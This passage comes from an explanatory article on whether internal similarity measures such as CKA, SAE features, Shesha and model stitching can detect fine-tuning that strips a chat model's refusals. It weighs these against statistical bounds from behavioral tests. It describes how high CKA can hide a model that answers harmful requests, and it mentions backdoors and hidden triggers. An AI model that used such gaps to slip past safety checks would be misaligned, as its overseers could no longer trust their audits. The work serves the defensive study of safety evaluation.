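A correlation over many models depends heavily on the large differences among them. If some models are untrained, badly damaged or built differently, both their representations and their behavior will differ a lot from those of the other models, and almost any reasonable index will score them as dissimilar. The team already knows that its fine-tuned model resembles the original, so it needs an index that can distinguish among models that all score near one.

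This is difficult because small changes barely lower CKA, as the deletion formula showed for single components. In their study of system prompts, Usama and Chang prove a bound that covers small changes of any kind. If such a change *E* turns the centered representation *X* into *X + E*, then approximately

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}(X,X+E)\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|E\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F}$$

Halving the change reduces the largest possible drop in CKA to a quarter.

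The following scores are invented. Suppose a team has twelve fine-tuned copies of a chat model that originally refused 98 percent of harmful requests.

| Copy (invented) | CKA with the original | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 95% |
| B | 0.997 | 97% |
| C | 0.995 | 40% |
| D | 0.992 | 98% |
| E | 0.990 | 96% |
| F | 0.94 | 90% |
| G | 0.90 | 83% |
| H | 0.85 | 74% |
| I | 0.78 | 61% |
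| J | 0.70 | 48% |
| K | 0.60 | 33% |
| L | 0.50 | 21% |

The rank correlation between CKA and the refusal rate is 0.73, close to the value that Usama and Chang found for system prompts. Most of this correlation comes from copies F to L, which a careful team would investigate anyway. Among the five copies that score 0.99 or higher, the correlation is −0.30. A team that released every copy in this range would release copy C, which answers most harmful requests. Across the other eleven copies, the correlation is 0.94, so a benchmark without a model like C would make CKA look excellent.

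In many benchmarks, copy C wouldn't stand out. Suppose researchers measure disagreement on 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and copy C differs from the original on 58 of the harmful prompts and no others. The disagreement is 0.58 percent. With a CKA of 0.995, copy C would fit the trend, among the models that have hardly changed, and would count as evidence that CKA tracks behavior. Researchers would see it as an exception only if they measured refusals of harmful requests separately.

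## Checking whether safety behavior survived further training

A team that relied on CKA would release copy C, the invented model that scores 0.995 but answers most harmful requests. The team could instead try a more sensitive internal measure. Several researchers have compared finer and coarser measures on the same models, and the finer ones usually detected more change. But they are better safety checks only if they respond more to harmful changes than to harmless ones.

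### Sparse features in Gemma

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model with 26 layers. One copy was trained on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one to solve grade-school math problems, one to refuse harmful requests, and one to call software tools. The first three were each trained on 2,000 examples, but the tool-calling copy was trained on only 50.

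Chopra then compared each copy with the original using two scores. The raw score is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same token, averaged over tokens. For the second score, Chopra passed both sets of activations through an SAE trained on the original model and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting feature values. The table gives both scores for layer 22 at the end of training, with the second score computed using the widest SAE (262,144 features).

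| Training data | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Math problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives an even lower figure for MultiNLI, 0.509, without naming the SAE behind it.

The gap between the columns looks dramatic, but part of it may come from the way the scores work. A raw cosine of 0.960 is an angle of 16 degrees. If two activation vectors of equal length differ by that angle, the difference between them is 28 percent of their length, which isn't a tiny change. Activations can also share a large constant part that hides differences in the rest. Suppose this part makes up a share *s* of the squared length, and the remaining parts, at right angles to it, have a cosine similarity of *c*. Then

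$$\cos_{\text{raw}}=s+(1-s)\,c$$

With *s* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.6, the raw cosine is 0.96. The SAE subtracts a constant from the activations before it computes the features, which may remove much of the shared part. It also sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a small change in the activations can switch a feature off. Centering the raw activations before comparing them would show how much of the gap comes from the constant part. CKA also centers its inputs, so we can't infer the CKA score from the high raw cosine.

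The SAE score is more sensitive, but it doesn't respond specifically to changes in safety. Training on refusals and on math produced nearly identical scores (0.707 and 0.708), and the copy trained on sentence pairs changed most. Chopra didn't test the behavior of any copy, so the results can't show which changes did harm.

Chopra looked at individual features, which could be more informative than an overall score, but someone who saw only the resulting lists couldn't have told which copy of the model had received safety training. To make the lists, Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, pushed the original model's activations along each one, and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted these features into seven groups by their descriptions. After refusal training, safety features made up 2 of the 30 recorded features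 at layer 7 and none of the 10 at layer 22. After MultiNLI training, they made up 1 of 10 at each layer.

The counts of 30 and 10 show only that layer 7 had three unusually disruptive directions and layer 22 had one, because the method keeps the ten most frequently switched features for each such direction. Chopra nevertheless concludes from these counts that safety training mainly affects early layers. The counts were the same for all three SAE widths that Chopra tried.

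### Geometric stability

Instead of comparing two models, Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, begins by asking how consistent a single representation is. The index, called Shesha, splits a layer's neurons at random into two halves. For each half it computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists of distances:

$$S(X)=\rho_s\big(D_X^{(1)},\,D_X^{(2)}\big)$$

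Here $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation, and a high value means both halves arrange the inputs in much the same way. Across 2,463 configurations, mostly altered versions of existing representations, Shesha's correlation with CKA averaged −0.01. The correlation was 0.76 for random alterations but −0.47 when Raju kept only the largest principal components. Stability does seem to be a different property from similarity, but it describes one model at a time, so a model could be equally stable before and after it stops refusing.

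To measure change between two models, Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, uses a different formula under the same name:

$$\mathrm{drift}=1-\rho_s(D_X,\,D_Y)$$

The drift formula compares the distances in one model with those in the other. This is representational similarity analysis, which Bo and colleagues had already tested alongside CKA. Raju attributes the formula's sensitivity to the fact that Shesha, unlike CKA, isn't invariant to rotation. That is true of the split-half formula, but the drift formula can't detect rotations because rotating a representation leaves all its cosine distances the same.

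Both papers claim that Shesha is nearly twice as sensitive as CKA, based on 23 pairs of language models, nearly all of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The average drift was 25.1 percent by Shesha and 12.9 percent by CKA. But these percentages are on different scales, so the larger one doesn't show that Shesha detects more. Converting a CKA of 0.871 to an angle, as the angular Procrustes score does, would raise its drift from 12.9 to about 33 percent without adding any information. Raju didn't measure how behavior differed within the pairs, so we can't tell whether Shesha's larger figures reflect anything harmful.

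One of the 23 pairs, an unintended control, consists of two Pythia models trained separately, one on text with duplicates removed. This pair had the lowest drift by CKA, 3.5 percent. Separate training therefore doesn't always change a representation more than instruction tuning does, at least in the averaged last-layer activations that Raju compared.

The claim about earlier warning comes from a different experiment, in which Raju added increasing amounts of random noise to 26 sentence-embedding models. Raju recorded the noise level at which each index first showed a drift of 5 percent, and tracked how accurately a classifier could tell positive sentences from negative ones using the embeddings. Shesha reached 5 percent at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 models (73 percent) and at the same level in the other 7.

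The different scales matter here too. At a noise level of 0.10, drift averaged 5.4 percent by Shesha and 3.9 percent by CKA. A team that set its CKA threshold at 3.9 percent would, on average, have received the warning at about the same point. Accuracy had fallen by only 0.4 percent by then, so both indices showed drift before the model lost much accuracy. Across the experiment, CKA tracked the loss of accuracy about as well as Shesha did, with a rank correlation of 0.937 compared with 0.927.

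Raju also tested how often the indices raised false alarms, using low-rank weight changes that lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent. With the same threshold for every index, Shesha and CKA each raised a false alarm in 7.3 percent of these cases and Procrustes distance in 44 percent. But the indices had nearly the same AUC, which here is the chance that an index ranks a damaged model above an undamaged one. The AUC was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA. Most of the false alarms therefore probably came from applying one threshold to indices with different scales. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each index its own baseline.

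These results are good evidence that several indices can detect general damage. But random noise damages many abilities at once, so the results provide little evidence about whether the indices can detect fine-tuning that removes only refusals.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests more directly whether a changed representation still works. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs.

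Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, used it on networks that label every pixel of an image. They trained a network to recognize 15 kinds of objects, then trained it further on 5 new kinds. For each layer *n*, they passed the activations of the further-trained network $f^{(1)}$ to the remaining layers of the original network $f^{(0)}$:

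$$h_n(x)=f^{(0)}_{>n}\big(f^{(1)}_{\le n}(x)\big)$$

If the combined network still recognizes the old objects, the first *n* layers still provide what the original later layers need. Researchers who stitch separately trained networks usually add a small trained layer to translate between them. Kalb and Beyerer found they could leave out this layer because their two networks were closely related.

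Ordinary fine-tuning nearly erased the network's ability to recognize the old classes. Two methods that penalize changes to important weights preserved more of this ability but still lost much of the original accuracy. When stitched at the later layers of the encoder, the first part of the network, networks trained with these two methods kept about 90 percent of the original score, compared with about 30 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Their performance collapsed at the third layer of the decoder, the part that produces the labels. In one example, the network stitched after layer 17 still recognized people, but the one stitched after layer 18 labeled them as background.

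CKA showed a much smaller change in the decoder. Kalb and Beyerer conclude that minor changes in the activations severely affected what the network could do. They plot this comparison without giving exact values, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain.

Kalb and Beyerer could also check whether stitching had found the harmful change. In the second round of training, objects from the old classes still appeared in the images but were labeled "background," which taught the network to stop recognizing them. They changed the training objective so that a pixel with this label could also belong to an old class. For one of the two methods, the sudden change between layers 17 and 18 disappeared, and the score on the old classes and background rose from 30.6 to 45.8 percent. A network trained on all the classes at once scored 55.7 percent.

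Of the finer measures compared here, stitching has the best evidence that it can find a harmful change where CKA shows little, as expected of a measure of behavior. The chat team could run the first 20 layers of the fine-tuned model, pass the activations to the original model's later layers, and count how many harmful requests the combined model refuses. A reversed refusal component, which CKA can't detect, would make the original model's layers give the wrong response.

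The result could still be misleading. If the fine-tuned model's later layers have adapted to a harmless change in the earlier ones, the original later layers may perform badly even though the fine-tuned model works well. If the damage is in the later layers, the stitched model can also refuse perfectly while the complete fine-tuned model doesn't.

The team should probably leave out the trained translation layer as well, because a layer trained to produce refusals could restore the behavior that fine-tuning had removed from the chat model. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) discusses earlier work by Smith and colleagues, who showed that networks relying on different visual cues can still work together once such a layer connects them. Athanasiadis and colleagues make the test stricter by training the layer on artificial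 inputs that look different but produce nearly the same activations in the first network.

### What a valid check needs

An internal score can replace a test of refusals only if the team knows how the score behaves when refusals disappear. This requires four things:

1. **Prompts that elicit the behavior.** The inputs must include harmful requests as well as harmless ones, and the team should also measure activations during the answer, since a refusal can fail after the first few words.
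2. **A baseline from harmless fine-tuning.** Several fine-tuned copies whose refusals the team has tested show how much the score changes when safety is intact.
3. **A positive control.** The team also needs copies that it knows have lost their refusals, preferably through different kinds of training. Without them, nobody knows whether the score would fall.
4. **A stated miss rate.** This is the share of unsafe copies that the check would pass as safe.

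The miss rate is the hardest to establish. Suppose the check catches all ten unsafe copies that the team has prepared. A check with a true miss rate of 26 percent would still do this about 5 percent of the time, so the team can only say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 26 percent. The check would have to catch 59 unsafe copies out of 59 to lower that limit to 5 percent. Even then, the result applies only to models that lose their refusals in ways similar to the prepared copies.

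Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They fine-tuned four chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice. They also trained a placebo model on correct medical advice with the same settings, to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

The smallest model originally recommended urgent care for 29 percent of 93 prompts describing medical emergencies. After harmful fine-tuning, this rate fell by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). The placebo's change was not statistically significant (−4.3 to +18.3 points). Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore have relevant prompts, a harmless comparison and a model known to behave worse. But the paper's main text gives no miss rate, and it gives CKA scores only for the harmful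 fine-tuning, so readers can't tell whether the placebo's scores would have been different.

The table compares several studies with the four requirements.

| Study | Prompts that elicit the behavior | Harmless baseline | Positive control | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra | no behavior tested | no | no | no |
| Raju | sentences with positive or negative sentiment | altered models with intact accuracy | altered models with reduced accuracy | about 10%, for Shesha |
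| Kalb and Beyerer | images of the old classes | no | networks that forgot old classes | no |
| Ciaperoni and colleagues | medical emergencies | one placebo, tested for behavior | models trained on harmful advice | no |
| Zhu and colleagues | harmful requests | harmless prompts, but no harmless fine-tune | two models with partly weakened safety | no |
| Wang and colleagues | patterns found by a search | clean image classifiers | backdoored image classifiers | at most 2.5% on small images |

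Only the backdoor detector of Wang and colleagues fully meets all four requirements for the behavior it targets. However, it works on image classifiers, and its final step is a behavioral test of whether the suspicious pattern still changes the outputs. Raju's miss rate applies to general accuracy after low-rank changes, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. None of the language-model studies in the table shows how often an internal score would miss a model that had lost its refusals.

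### What 300 prompts can show

A behavioral test gives a usable bound with much less work. Suppose the team draws 300 harmful prompts independently from the kind of requests it expects, and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of seeing no failures would be

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If the model failed on 1 percent of such requests, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 prompts would be 0.049. The team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 percent. A single failure among the 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6 percent. With *n* prompts and no failures, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

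A CKA of 0.99 doesn't bound a model's failure rate, because a model can have that score whether its refusals are intact or entirely gone. Computing CKA on more prompts would make the score more precise but still wouldn't show how often the model fails.

The 1 percent limit depends on how the team chose the prompts. Ten paraphrases each of 30 requests aren't 300 independent prompts. If the model responds the same way to every paraphrase of a request, the test effectively has only 30 prompts, and the limit is close to 10 percent. The limit also applies only to the kind of requests sampled, so a test with plainly worded requests doesn't measure how the model responds to jailbreaks or a hidden trigger.

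Errors in judging the answers also weaken the result. If the judge recognizes only 80 percent of harmful answers, finding none among 300 puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at about 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent. Even a limit of 1 percent may be too high for a widely used model, because up to 1,000 of every 100,000 similar requests could still get harmful answers.

### Where behavioral tests fall short

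Errors in judging can be much larger when the model has been fine-tuned. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets, using four combinations of training settings. They saved each model after each of five passes through the data and tested every saved version on 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks.

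Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to answer everything in that format. They answered even harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that these labels reflected a lack of ability rather than a lack of safety. Counting refusals would also be misleading, because a single letter neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it.

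The choice of judge also mattered when the answers made sense. For models trained on general instructions, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard's labels with those of a judge that checks only whether the model complied with the request. The two didn't agree well, so a team could reach different conclusions about the same fine-tuning depending on which it used. Using both judges, reading a sample of the answers, and counting incoherent answers separately would make labeling errors easier to find.

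In most cases, harmful answers became more frequent during the first one or two passes through the data and less frequent later. A test of an early checkpoint could therefore misrepresent the final model, so the team has to test the version it intends to release.

Even a test scored without error shows only how the model behaves now. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that a model can pass an audit and still fail after a minor update, because testing outputs doesn't explain what produces them. In the unlearning experiments of Xu and colleagues, a little retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, which shows how easily further training can reverse a good test result.

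Refusals could be fragile in the same way, and the 300-prompt test wouldn't reveal it. Internal measurements might reveal it, but a high CKA score wouldn't, since CKA was close to 1 for many of the models whose knowledge returned. The more direct test is to fine-tune a copy a little further, on the kind of data later users might choose, and count its refusals again. This test is especially important if the team plans to release the weights, because it can't control what others do with them.

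### Using internal comparisons to guide tests

Internal comparisons are more useful for deciding where in a model to look. In the smallest model that Ciaperoni and colleagues trained on harmful medical advice, CKA similarity to the original model stayed high in the early layers and fell in the last three, with the largest drop in the third-to-last. The pattern was nearly the same when they paraphrased the prompts or repeated the training with different random seeds.

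They then tested whether the third-to-last layer mattered by replacing the harmful model's activations there with the original model's while the harmful model was writing its answers. The rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 20.4. The same replacement at the third layer had no significant effect. Putting the harmful model's activations into the original model lowered its rate by 18.3 points.

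This shows that researchers can use CKA to find a layer where the change affects behavior. It is weaker evidence that this layer is the most important one. Replacing the activations so close to the output means the original model does most of the computation, so replacing them at another late layer might have worked just as well. Li and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how much a layer changes and how much it matters, so the team should test several layers before drawing a conclusion.

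Individual features can suggest what to test next. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained an SAE on activations from both the original and the harmful model, so that the same features described both. One feature that became less active after harmful fine-tuning responded to prompts about acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had become less active, and none of the eight was among the 20 most active features in the harmful model. Someone who examined only that model would probably have missed them.

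A team that saw this result could write new prompts about burns and poisoning and check whether the model still recommends urgent care. The chat team could do the same with the harmful requests whose activations changed most compared with its harmless fine-tunes. If the model fails on these prompts, the team has found a problem that a random sample might have missed. But the team can't count these prompts toward the 300 behind the 1 percent limit, because it chose them for looking suspicious instead of drawing them at random from the requests it expects.
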